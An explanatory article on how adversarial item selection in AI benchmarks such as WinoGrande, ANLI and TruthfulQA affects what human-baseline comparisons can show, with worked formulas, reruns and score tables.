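# What human baselines mean on AI safety tests whose items were chosen to defeat models

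## How tests are built to defeat models, and what a human baseline is

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. It consists of items, each a single question, task or prompt, and an answer key, which lists the answers that count as correct. A system's score is usually the percentage of items on which its answer matches the key. Researchers often give some of the same items to people and report the result next to the models' scores. This result, the human baseline, is the score of a stated group of people on a test's items under stated conditions. Readers who have never seen the test can't tell whether a score of 63% is poor or excellent, and knowing that ordinary people get 78% partly answers that question.

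Builders of many benchmarks, including some safety tests, start with a candidate pool, meaning all the items that exist before selection, and test an AI model on it. They are more likely to include items that the model fails. Any procedure with this effect is adversarial selection, and the model whose failures guide the selection is the adversary model.

This makes the comparison with people hard to interpret. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) worked with SNLI, a test in which each item gives two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. On the original test, the language model RoBERTa scored 92.6% and people scored 88.1%. The researchers then filtered out items that looked easy for RoBERTa and retrained it on what remained. RoBERTa now scored 62.6% and people 77.8%, so the model went from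 4.5 points ahead of people to 15.2 points behind. The smaller training set explains a little of the model's fall, since RoBERTa scored 88.3% after training on a random sample of the same size. Most of the rest comes from the choice of items. Because the items were chosen to be hard for the model, its low score was expected, and it is unclear what the human score of 77.8% adds.

### Ways of selecting items

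The simplest method is to run a model on a pool of questions and discard those it answers correctly. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, did this with two simple programs and 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school exams. One program searched a large body of web text for sentences that matched the question together with each answer option, and picked the option with the best match. The other picked the option whose words appeared near the question's words more often than chance would predict. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge Set. This filter removed a question about which property of air a barometer measures, because many sentences on the web link barometers to air pressure. It kept a question about which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but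 "mineral" often appears near "hardness", one of the wrong options.

Recent tests use the same method with much stronger models, but vary in strictness. For *KMMMU* (2026), a test built from Korean exam questions, researchers started with 68,214 questions, removed duplicates and broken images, and then ran four models in turn, dropping each question once any model answered it correctly. This left 3,466 questions, about one in twenty. *ARCH-B* (2026), a test for models that handle images as well as text, was less strict. It sent a question to manual review if no more than two of four models answered it correctly. Of 2,200 candidates, 1,013 passed this filter, including 610 that two of the models had solved. *EuroExec* (2026), whose title reports that leading models fall short of expert judgement on executive decisions, used a "Difficulty Gate" that excluded any question on which a small model,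 Claude Haiku 4.5, met more than 60% of a grading checklist on average over five attempts.

AFLite (short for lightweight adversarial filtering) is less direct, because the adversary model never has to answer the items it is filtering. It only supplies an internal representation of each one, a long list of numbers, and much weaker classifiers try to predict the answer from those numbers. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced the procedure for a test of commonsense reasoning in which each item is a sentence with a blank and two candidates to fill it. Crowd workers had written and checked about 53,000 items. From there the steps were:

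1. Train RoBERTa briefly on 6,000 of the items, set those aside for good, and use the model to turn each of the other 47,000 or so into numbers.
2. Draw 10,000 items at random, train a linear classifier to predict the right answer from the numbers alone, and have it predict all the items outside the draw. Do this 64 times with fresh draws.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of predictions. An item that 50 classifiers predicted, 45 of them correctly, gets 0.9.
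4. Remove the 500 items with the highest scores, provided those scores are at least 0.75.
5. Go back to step 2 with what is left. Stop when a round removes fewer than 500 items or the pool is down to 10,000.

The final dataset had 12,282 items. One discarded item described a monkey who loved playing with the balls but ignored the blocks because he found them exciting (or, in the twin version, dull). A classifier can get this right by matching the pleasant word to the thing the monkey liked, without understanding why he ignored the blocks. Le Bras and colleagues later gave the procedure a theoretical basis. Ideally, it would find the subset of items, above some minimum size, on which the best classifier using those numbers does worst. A large pool has too many subsets to check, so AFLite instead removes the most predictable items in successive batches.

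Another method has people write test items against a live model. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each writer a short passage and a target label, such as "definitely incorrect", and asked for a sentence that fit the label but would fool the model. The writer saw the model's probabilities immediately. If the model had answered correctly, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Writers earned a bonus for each success that other people confirmed, and the test sets contain only confirmed successes. In the first round, writers worked against a single version of the language model BERT, which therefore scored zero on that round's test, though it scored 91.3% on SNLI. In later rounds, writers faced a model drawn at random from a group, so a zero was no longer guaranteed, but the groups still scored around 20%, below the 33%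 expected from guessing.

Finally, builders can select whole tasks. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), a collection of language-understanding tasks, started from about 30 proposals. The team dropped those with unsuitable licences or formats, tested a BERT-based model and a group of people on the rest, and cut tasks that were too easy for the model or too hard for people without long training, leaving eight. Selecting tasks is coarser than selecting items, since a task on which BERT trailed people could still contain many items that BERT got right.

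### Why builders do it

As models approach the maximum score on a test, it becomes harder to tell good systems from better ones. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) points out that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. SuperGLUE replaced an earlier collection of tests, GLUE, on which the best system had scored 88.4 against 87.1 for people by July 2019, little more than a year after GLUE's launch. By 2021, models had little room left to improve on SuperGLUE's eight tasks either. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that models beat average human accuracy on so many benchmarks that some researchers fear running out of difficult ones.

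High scores can also come from shortcuts. When Le Bras and colleagues hid the first sentence of every SNLI item, RoBERTa still chose the right label 72.0% of the time. The task is to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, so the model must have relied on habits of the people who wrote the items, such as using certain words more often with one label. After filtering, RoBERTa scored 48.5% with the first sentence still hidden. This is good evidence that the filter removes some shortcuts but not all of them.

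Another reason to choose items that defeat models is to find the models' faults and fix them. Nie and colleagues added each round's items to the training data for the next round's model. The share of attempts to fool the model that produced a confirmed error fell from 18% in the first round to under 9% in the third, even though the third round drew on a wider range of texts.

Safety researchers have adopted these methods for much the same reasons. TruthfulQA (2021), a test of truthfulness, dropped most of the draft questions that the model GPT-3 answered correctly. One part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) kept only factual questions that none of five open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) could answer. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) released both an ordinary test of moral judgement and an adversarially filtered "Hard Test".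 Its best model averaged 71.0% on the ordinary test and 47.9% on the Hard Test.

When tests for harmful content are built to defeat models, people usually write the items while trying to fool a live model. Nie and colleagues mention a 2019 project that used this method to make classifiers for unsafe dialogue more robust. The Dynabench platform uses it for hate speech detection, although *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) found that most Dynabench tasks reported no human score. Tests of dangerous expertise, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, are a less clear case. They rely on comparisons with human experts, and they could use the same filter as general expert exams like Humanity's Last Exam (2025), which admitted questions only after leading models had failed them. But a test of expertise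 can be very hard without such a filter.

### The coverage objection

Bowman and Dahl agree that the old benchmarks are in trouble but reject this solution. Their main objection is that filtering can remove every item that requires a skill the adversary model already has, even when that skill is essential to the task. Suppose that 100 items in a pool of 1,000 depend on understanding the word "not", and the adversary gets all of them right, so none enters the test. A later model that fails all 100 would lose ten points on the full pool, but its test score would be unaffected. A new model can therefore rise in the rankings by making different mistakes from the adversary's, even if it makes no fewer. Bowman and Dahl worry that this rewards researchers for building models that are different but no better. They note in a footnote that, at the extreme, anyone could give any imperfect model a test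 made up entirely of its own errors. Declerck and colleagues add that a large share of adversarial items may give rare events too much weight.

Test builders defend filtering by arguing that the items they discard are mostly redundant or solvable by shortcuts. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a filtered third of SNLI and tested it on HANS, a separate test designed to catch models that judge by overlapping words. It scored 46.3% in one category and 38.5% in another, compared with 28.2% and 21.7% after training on all of SNLI. It did slightly worse on some other outside tests, but this is still impressive for a third of the data.

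That result is about training, though. A model may learn more from a small set of hard examples even if a test made of the same examples misses much of what the task requires. People's scores fell by ten points on the filtered SNLI, and Le Bras and colleagues grant that the filter may have removed items that were easy but involved no shortcut.

The objection matters less when a test is meant to find a model's weaknesses, because little is lost if the model's strengths go unmeasured. Bowman and Dahl themselves leave room for occasional adversarial competitions alongside ordinary testing. These would compare how hard it is to find valid items that defeat each of several systems. The objection matters more when a reader takes the filtered score as a measure of general ability. In that case, it helps to keep the discarded items available. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test of answering questions from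 a large collection of documents, leaves out the 113 of 246 questions that two AI agents both solved, but a fuller edition keeps them, so anyone can see how a system does on both editions.

### What goes into a human baseline

The human baseline also depends on how researchers choose to measure it. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) lists several methods: averaging the scores of individual judges, taking their majority vote, measuring how often annotators agree, and testing experts, often the researchers who made the dataset.

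A majority vote can score quite differently from the individuals who cast it. If three people each answer 80% of two-choice items correctly, and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. On WinoGrande, the majority vote of three crowd workers scored 94.0%, against 79.1% for the best model. With independent mistakes, that would imply individual scores of about 85%. People tend to get the same items wrong, so the typical worker probably did better than that, but the 15-point lead still compares the model with a panel of three rather than with one person.

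The conditions behind human baselines vary just as much. Declerck and colleagues traced the baselines for SuperGLUE and found pay ranging from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, with some rates undisclosed. On six of the ten tasks they examined, models answered the whole test while people answered a random 100 items, which for one task was 3% of the test. It also matters who the people are. The answer key for Hendrycks and colleagues' moral scenarios came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain, and annotators in India matched it on 93.9% of the ordinary commonsense items. The remaining 6% may partly reflect moral disagreement, which is scored as error.

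*RAIL* (2026), which tests how well models understand sound, has a baseline that is easier to interpret. Its human group was 24 adults with normal hearing and no special expertise. The researchers drew 20 items at random for each of 32 abilities, 640 out of roughly 6,000, and averaged the scores of the people who answered each item. For the comparison, they computed the models' scores on the same 640 items. For chemical and biological tests, the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had, and what time and resources they were given. It also asks for any differences between the human and model versions of the test.

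## What a claim of below-human performance asserts

Once a test has a human baseline, its builders usually report a raw gap, which is the human score minus the model's score on the items of the test. Readers can take a raw gap of 20 points in three ways:

- The model is lower on these items. Its answers matched the key less often than people's answers did.
- The model is lower over a target population of items, a wider range of items with stated weights. An example is all the medical questions that patients ask in a year, each weighted by how often they ask it.
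- The model is lower in ability. It has less of some underlying capacity, such as reading comprehension, that affects its answers to many items, including items nobody has written yet.

Researchers need little more than the two scores to show that a model did worse than people on these items. The model and the people must answer the same items, or random samples of them, under the same answer key, and there must be enough answers to rule out chance. The claim can hold even if a builder kept only the items the model failed, because it covers only performance on those items.

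A claim about a target population also needs a link between the test and that population. Someone has to define the population, then either draw test items from it at random or know enough about how the test differs from it to reweight the results. Adversarial selection breaks this link because whether an item enters the test depends on the model's answer to it. Suppose a person and a model each answer 900 of 1,000 items correctly, and a builder keeps only the 100 that the model failed. The model scores 0% on the new test, and the person scores about 90% if their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The gap is about 90 points, although both scored 90% on the full pool.

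A claim about ability is harder still to support. Researchers have to infer ability from answers, and the inference goes wrong if something other than ability causes the difference between the two scores. In an extreme case from *TriEval* (2026), a procedure for testing language models, a model running on a laptop scored 83.3% on 30 questions from TruthfulQA, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku scored 0% because it wrote explanations where the test expected a single letter. Claude Haiku did score lower, but this is no evidence that it knew less.

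A raw gap between human and model scores on selected items directly supports only the claim that the model did worse on those items. A broader claim needs evidence from elsewhere.

### A score as an average over difficulty

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, give a formula that shows how a score depends on the choice of items. Give each item a difficulty z, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, and let s(z) be a model's expected score on items of difficulty z. On a test with n items, the model's score is

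S(test) = [s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ)] / n

Each range of difficulty therefore counts in proportion to the number of items in it. The score over a target population is the same kind of average, with the population's weights instead of the test's:

S(target) = ∫ s(z) dμ(z)

where μ is the distribution of difficulty in the population. Sun and colleagues compare models with each other, but the algebra also works for a person and a model, provided that one difficulty scale fits both.

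Suppose all items are either easy or hard. People score 95% on the easy items and 80% on the hard ones, while a model scores 97% and 50%. If 80% of the items in the target population are easy, people average 92% and the model 87.6%, a gap of 4.4 points. If only 20% of the items in a builder's test are easy, the averages are 83% and 59.4%, and the gap widens to 23.6 points, although accuracy on each type of item is unchanged. The model would average higher than people if more than about 94% of the items were easy.

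Sun and colleagues also prove a limit on this distortion. Let D be the difference between two scores. Then

|D(test) − D(target)| ≤ L × W

Here L is the fastest rate at which the gap between the two sides changes as difficulty rises. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance that the test's items would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the target population. In the example, the gap goes from −2 to 30 points over half the scale, so L is 0.64. To match the population, 60% of the items would have to move by 0.5, so W is 0.3. The limit is 0.64 × 0.3, or 19.2 points, which equals the difference between 23.6 and 4.4. If the gap over the target population is larger than L × W, the side that is ahead on the population must also be ahead on the test. In the example that gap is only 4.4 points, so there is no such guarantee.

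Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks to see how uneven real tests are, using the answers of 12 models of widely varying strength for 21 of them. They compared each benchmark with an even spread of difficulty, and W was at least 0.10 on ten of them. The highest value was 0.178, for the science test ScienceQA, which would allow a distortion of about 11 points at the rate in the example. An even spread is a neutral default for someone with no particular use in mind, and Sun and colleagues don't present it as the right target for every purpose. They also cut eight mathematics tests down to subsets with a more even spread, and checked whether each then ranked models more like the other seven did. The rank correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.79 for Minerva-Math and didn't change for three of the eight.

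Reweighting can correct an uneven mix of item difficulties only where there are items to reweight. On eight of the 25 benchmarks, at least a tenth of the difficulty scale had no items. A filter that removes every easy item leaves this kind of gap, and no calculation on the remaining items can recover how the model would have done on the easy ones.

The limit also assumes that a model's chance of success depends only on an item's difficulty. Adversarial selection can violate this assumption. If a builder keeps the items that an adversary model failed, that model will do worse on them than on discarded items of the same difficulty. Some of this shortfall is bad luck that would disappear on a retest (regression to the mean), and some comes from the model's particular weaknesses. A filtered test could therefore match the target population's difficulty exactly, with W equal to zero, and still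 understate the adversary model's score.

The other assumption is that a single scale of difficulty is enough. Sun and colleagues tried models with two or three scales on 15 of the smaller benchmarks, but most of the fits were unstable. This shows that their data can't support more than one scale, not that one scale is enough. Items also differ in other ways that affect scores. Declerck and colleagues describe a study of BART, a language model, on a set of factual questions called WebQuestions. BART's accuracy fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data. A person would have no reason to find those questions so much harder. Sun and colleagues estimated difficulty from models alone, so their results don't show whether people and models share a scale.

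### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a widely used safety test, allows an unusual check because its builders filtered only about half of its questions. The 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Each is meant to draw out an imitative falsehood, a false statement that a model is likely to produce because people often write it. For example, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that if you smash a mirror, you will have seven years of bad luck.

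TruthfulQA began with questions that some people would answer falsely. It put each one to GPT-3-175B several times and discarded those the model consistently answered correctly, which left 437. It then added 380 questions that were written using what had been learned about what fooled the model, but were not tested on it.

An answer counts as truthful if it avoids stating a falsehood, so "I have no comment" passes. The best result came from GPT-3-175B with a prompt that warned against common myths and told it to answer "I have no comment" if in any doubt. It was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for humans, a gap of 36 points. When answers also had to be informative, the scores were 21% and 87%, a gap of 66 points.

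"Humans" here means one outside researcher, whom Lin and colleagues recruited to answer 250 randomly chosen questions with internet access and a suggested time of two minutes each. The researcher's score was 94% true answers, with a margin of error of about three points either side from the random choice of questions. A single participant can't show how much scores would vary from person to person. Lin and colleagues also suspect that some of the 6% of answers judged false were disagreements with the answer key.

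### The filtered and unfiltered halves

Lin and colleagues published average truth scores for all the questions and for the unfiltered ones. These scores give partial credit for partly true answers. Readers can calculate the scores on the filtered questions by subtraction.

| Model | All 817 | Unfiltered 380 | Filtered 437 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-175B, standard prompt (the adversary model) | 20.9% | 28.4% | 14.4% |
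| GPT-3-175B, "helpful" prompt | 58.6% | 59.5% | 57.8% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 26.1% | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.3% | 29.8% | 28.9% |

The adversary model did about half as well on the filtered questions as on the unfiltered ones, a gap of 14 points. Some of that gap may reflect a difference in general difficulty between the two sets. The other two models, which weren't used in the filtering, had gaps of five points and one point. That suggests that filtering lowered the adversary model's score on the filtered half by roughly 9 to 13 points. With the helpful prompt, the same network had a gap of less than two points, so most of the reduction was specific to the combination of network and prompt that Lin and colleagues used as their filter.

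This matters for the 36-point gap between the human and the best model, because the model's 58% came from the helpful prompt. Filtering seems to explain very little of that gap. Lin and colleagues don't report separate human scores for filtered and unfiltered questions, but the participant gave about 15 false answers, and about 116 of the 250 questions would have been unfiltered. In the worst case, with all 15 false answers on unfiltered questions, the participant would still have scored 87% on them, about 27 points above the best model.

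The unfiltered questions are not a neutral sample, though, because their writers also expected models to get them wrong, as *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) points out. Lin and colleagues made a more neutral set by changing one to three words in each question. GPT-3-175B wrongly answered that fortune cookies originated in China, for example, but correctly answered that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. The largest GPT-3 and GPT-J models did well on the altered questions, so their low scores on TruthfulQA come mainly from its focus on misconceptions, which the filtered and unfiltered questions share.

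In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) compared TruthfulQA's filtered and unfiltered questions again, using two later GPT-3 models, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002. Both models did significantly better on the unfiltered questions. The researchers mainly wanted to test whether newer models had benefited from TruthfulQA being public. To do this, they wrote a retro-holdout, a set of new questions similar enough to an existing test's to stand in for questions held back from publication. Theirs imitated the unfiltered questions in one category, Misconceptions. People shown two old questions and a new one picked out the new one 31% of the time, no better than guessing.

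Haimes and colleagues then ran twenty models on both sets. Some scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones, and GPT-4 scored 11 points higher. This is good evidence that public questions inflate scores, but the exact size of the inflation is less certain. Haimes and colleagues checked whether the sets were equally hard using three models that predate TruthfulQA. The margins of error for two of those models were seven or eight points, so the check could have missed a modest difference in difficulty.

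They couldn't do the same for the filtered questions, because the version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues used as a filter is no longer available. Without it, nobody can draw new items by the same procedure. This is a problem for any claim about a target population, because the population behind the filtered half depends partly on that model's errors.

### Where newer models stand

The 58% is a 2020 model's score. In 2021, larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. With the standard prompt, GPT-3's smallest version answered 37.0% of the questions truthfully and its largest 20.4%. That pattern has since reversed. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now often score highest.

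Many scores for newer models come from multiple-choice versions of the test, so they aren't directly comparable with the 94%, which came from free-form answers. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, using only patterns in the answer options. Evans and colleagues replaced that version with one that has two options per question. Nearly all models score higher on the new version, which they take as a sign that the extra options had given models no clear advantage. This is weak evidence, because guessing between two options is also easier than guessing among several.

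### What the TruthfulQA gap supports

The claim that models perform worse than humans on these items is well supported. GPT-3-175B gave false answers to TruthfulQA's questions far more often than one researcher with a web browser did.

Whether the model was worse than people depends on which population of questions the claim covers. For questions about common misconceptions, of the kind researchers write to catch models out, the unfiltered half supports the claim for models of that period. There is much less evidence about the questions people ask an AI system in daily life. Lin and colleagues say that their questions did not come from a deployed system and may overstate or understate how truthful one is. If questions like theirs made up 5% of everyday use, and people and the model did equally well on everything else, the 36-point gap would shrink to 1.8 points.

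The claim about ability is the weakest. GPT-3-175B was truthful 20.4% of the time with the standard prompt, 58.1% with the helpful one, and 12.5% with one that imitated a conspiracy theorist. The network was the same each time, so at most one of these figures could measure a fixed ability to be truthful. If the scores measured ability, the smallest GPT-3 would also be more able than the largest, although its higher score came partly from answers that were true but uninformative.

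The conditions also differed, since the participant could search the web and GPT-3 could not. *WebGPT* (2021) describes a version of GPT-3 with a text-based browser. That version did better on TruthfulQA than the other models Lin and colleagues later compared, but still fell well short of the human baseline. Web access alone therefore doesn't explain the gap, although it probably accounts for some of it.

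### "Superhuman" scores in language tests

The same problems arise when models outscore people. Declerck and colleagues examined claims of "superhuman" language models and found that the word usually meant a higher score than the human baseline on a public leaderboard. The best systems beat people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, and the human baseline ranked eighth overall. On SQuAD2.0, a test of reading comprehension, it ranked thirtieth. The baselines in language tests often came from groups of crowd workers, a lower standard than in chess, where Deep Blue had to play Garry Kasparov.

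SQuAD1.1, an earlier version of the reading test, shows how little such a result can mean. Workers marked the shortest piece of a passage that answered a question, and the researchers got a human score by checking one worker's answer against the others'. The best system later beat this score by 8.3 points on exact matches. It had become better than a single worker at predicting which words other workers would mark, which is an achievement on these items but doesn't show that the system reads better than people do.

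Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman language ability, and that without better experiments nobody could claim the opposite either. Among other changes, they recommend that test builders balance easy and hard items and report accuracy so that it can be analyzed by difficulty. Readers could then work out the gap between humans and models for any mix of items.

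## How selection lowers the model's score

A model may fail an item by chance or because of a lasting weakness, and adversarial selection includes items of both kinds. Running the model again on the selected items helps to tell them apart.

### Bowman's zero-score argument

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that absolute scores on adversarially collected tests are meaningless as measures of a model's ability. The argument has four steps:

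1. Any imperfect model gives wrong answers to some possible items.
2. A builder can collect such items and make a test out of nothing else.
3. The model scores zero on this test, however rare its mistakes are elsewhere.
4. A strong model and a weak one can both score zero in this way, so the zero is no evidence of how able either one is.

Bowman adds that models similar enough to the adversary model should also score very badly, however capable they are, and that a test builder could even choose items on which a careful human would score zero.

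When a test includes only items the model fails, its score doesn't show how often it fails in general, but the size of the search for those items does. To find 100 items that the model fails, a builder needs about 1,000 candidates if the model fails one in ten, and about 100,000 if it fails one in a thousand. The model scores zero on the test in both cases. For Adversarial NLI (ANLI), Nie and colleagues reported that writers took an average of 199 seconds to produce each confirmed error in the first round, 355 in the second, and 284 in the third, which used more varied texts.

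Many readers look only at the score and overlook how the items were chosen. Bowman cites a 2020 paper by Talmor and colleagues that used ANLI results to claim that language models ignore negation. Items chosen because a model failed them can show that it sometimes mishandles negation, but they can't show how often.

Bowman limits the conclusion to absolute scores and, in a footnote, calls the question of whether these tests can fairly compare models "largely orthogonal." In another footnote, Bowman acknowledges that AFLite avoids the most direct route to a score of zero because it filters items with weak classifiers, but warns that it can still distort absolute scores by any amount.

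### Bad luck and lasting weaknesses

Suppose a human and a model each answer half of 100 items correctly. The human has a 50% chance on every item. The model has an 82% chance on 50 of the items and an 18% chance on the other 50. A builder runs the model once and keeps the items it fails. On average, the builder keeps 9 of the items the model is good at and 41 of the items it is bad at.

The model's recorded score on these 50 items is 0%. If it answered them again, it would on average get 82% of the 9 and 18% of the 41 right, or about 15 of the 50, for a score of about 30%. The human would still average 50%. The raw gap is therefore 50 points with the recorded run, about 20 points with a fresh run, and zero on the original 100 items.

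The rise from 0% to 30% is regression to the mean. When someone picks cases for a low first result, and that result was partly chance, the next result tends to be higher even though the model hasn't changed. The remaining 20-point shortfall would persist however many times the model was rerun, because the test now contains far more of the items the model is bad at.

The size of this shortfall depends on how much the model's chances vary from item to item. An item on which the model's chance of success is p enters the test with probability 1 − p. The expected score on a fresh run is therefore the average of p(1 − p) divided by the average of 1 − p, which simplifies to

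fresh score = m − v / (1 − m)

where m is the model's average chance over the whole pool and v is the variance of its chances. In the example, m is 0.5 and v is 0.32², or about 0.10, which gives 0.30. The table compares this model with two others that have the same average.

| Test-taker | All 100 items | Selected items, recorded run | Selected items, fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, 50% chance on every item | 50% | 50% | 50% |
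| Model, 50% chance on every item | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Model, 82% on half and 18% on half | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| Model, always right on half and always wrong on half | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A fresh run can separate chance failures from lasting weaknesses, but it can't make the test representative. The model with 82% and 18% chances really is worse than the human on most of the selected items, but it is better on most of the items the builder threw away. Specialists in human testing would ask whether the selected items show differential item functioning, meaning that they are harder for one group than for another of equal ability.

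### Reruns of real models

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment close to this example. Crowd workers read a passage, wrote a question about it and marked the answer in the text. A model answered immediately, and the researchers kept the question only if the model's answer overlapped too little with the worker's. They did this separately with three models of increasing strength, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, to make the three parts of the AdversarialQA dataset. They then retrained each model ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the training examples.

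Each original model had no exact-match answers on the test questions collected against it. The retrained versions averaged 11.6% for BiDAF, 18.9% for BERT and 16.1% for RoBERTa. People scored 63.9% on the BERT questions, so retraining BERT cut its gap with people from 64 points to 45.

The workers had beaten BERT in 47% of their attempts, so BERT had won about 53%. Its retrained versions scored far below that on the selected questions, so most of the loss seems to persist after retraining. The comparison is rough, because an answer could beat the worker without matching the key exactly. Retraining also produces a slightly different model, so some of the recovery may come from losing the quirks of one particular training run.

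A single rerun can also mislead. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained the large version of RoBERTa ten times and tested it on MNLI, a test like SNLI with more varied texts. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.17 points on MNLI, but 5.25 points on a set of numerical-reasoning items adapted from it. The difference arose mainly because many items in such specialized sets resemble one another, so a small change in the model can flip its answers to all of them together. Averaging several runs gives a better estimate of how much of a low score was luck.

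### Eighteen models as filters

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied selection on a larger scale, using 18 models and four datasets: SNLI, MNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of commonsense reasoning, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They adapted AFLite so that its weak classifiers learned only from training items and then removed the test items whose answers they could predict. Each of the 18 models served in turn as the adversary, which meant that the classifiers used that model's numerical representations of the items. They then tested fully trained versions of all 18 models on each filtered test.

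The kind of luck in the 100-item example can have little effect in this design, because the filter never used the answers of the models that later took the test. Those models scored lower mainly because the selected items were harder for them.

Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. When the test was filtered with the strongest adversary, a large version of DeBERTa that had scored 90.8%, no model scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. SNLI scores also fell almost to chance under strong filters. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, most models stayed far above chance, perhaps because these tests were already harder and the weak classifiers could remove fewer items.

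In general, stronger adversaries produced harder tests, but a few of the weakest models scored slightly better on three of the datasets as the adversary got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering with a weak adversary keeps the items that defeat simple rules of thumb, which weak models rely on. Stronger adversaries can solve some of those items, so the filter removes them.

These results are also relevant to whether filtered tests can be used to compare models, a question Bowman set aside. The models' ranking changed with the adversary, most of all on MNLI and SNLI. Under strong filters, nearly all the MNLI scores fell between 35% and 45%, a range so narrow that a few items can move a model several places. The unstable ranking may therefore reflect noise as much as bias.

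The evidence of bias against the adversary was clearer. When Phang and colleagues filtered a test with the same pretrained model they were evaluating, that model never rose in the ranking and usually fell several places. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall. Phang and colleagues recommend against using the adversary to measure a filtered test's difficulty.

Five crowd workers had labeled each test item in MNLI and SNLI, and at least three had to agree for an item to be included. The stronger the adversary, the lower the average agreement on the items left after filtering. The items that AFLite removed in its first pass had high agreement whichever model was the adversary. Some of the remaining items may be difficult, and others may be ambiguous or mislabeled.

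### Items written against a live model

Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ANLI and AdversarialQA, although only two of their 18 models, BERT and RoBERTa, had been used as adversaries for these datasets. They trained the models on ordinary data. On ANLI's first round, written against BERT, about half the models scored at chance and the stronger ones scored well above it. On the second and third rounds, written against RoBERTa, most models scored at chance, the largest DeBERTa models scored higher, and RoBERTa scored clearly below chance. On AdversarialQA, the questions collected against stronger adversaries were generally harder for all the models.

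RoBERTa did worse than guessing, which would get about a third of the items right. That is hard to explain by low ability alone, and it suggests that the writers had found sentences that reliably lead this type of model to a wrong answer.

Nie and colleagues' results show how much a model's score can depend on which model the items were chosen to defeat. With the same training data, BERT scored 91.3% on SNLI and RoBERTa 92.6%, a difference of 1.3 points. On ANLI's first round, BERT scored zero because the items were chosen from those it got wrong, while RoBERTa scored 47.6%. RoBERTa was the better model, but by much less than the ANLI gap suggests.

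The weaknesses of the model that writers try to fool can also affect what a test covers. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), a linguist spent several hundred hours tagging the reasoning needed for 3,200 ANLI items. The reasoning involved numbers in 40.8% of first-round items, 38.5% of second-round items and 20.3% of third-round items. The share may have fallen because models trained on earlier rounds got better at numerical items, which left writers with fewer ways to fool them with numbers. But the third round also added news, fiction and other texts to the Wikipedia passages used in earlier rounds, which could explain some or all of the fall.

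### How the results age

A model's failures on a selected test can quickly become outdated as evidence about AI in general. A well-known example comes from Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, who altered existing items instead of filtering them. They took 1,000 questions from the reading test SQuAD and added a distracting sentence to the end of the paragraph that went with each one. One question was "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" The procedure had four steps:

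1. Change key words in the question, so that "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Pick a false answer of the same grammatical type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. Combine them into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five crowd workers separately correct the grammar, and have others remove any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the right answer.

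Each item had up to five versions. In the harsher of two tests, AddSent, a model's score on an item was its worst result across the versions. In the milder test, AddOneSent, every model was tested on the same randomly chosen version. Scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the words of an answer match the answer key.

| Test-taker | Original questions | AddOneSent | AddSent |
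|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority vote of three) | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |
| Average of 16 models, 2017 | 75.4 | 46.6 (calculated) | 36.4 |
| ReasoNet ensemble, 2017 | 81 | 50 | 39 |
| BERT-Base, 2018 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet-Base, 2019 | 89 | 77 | 69 |

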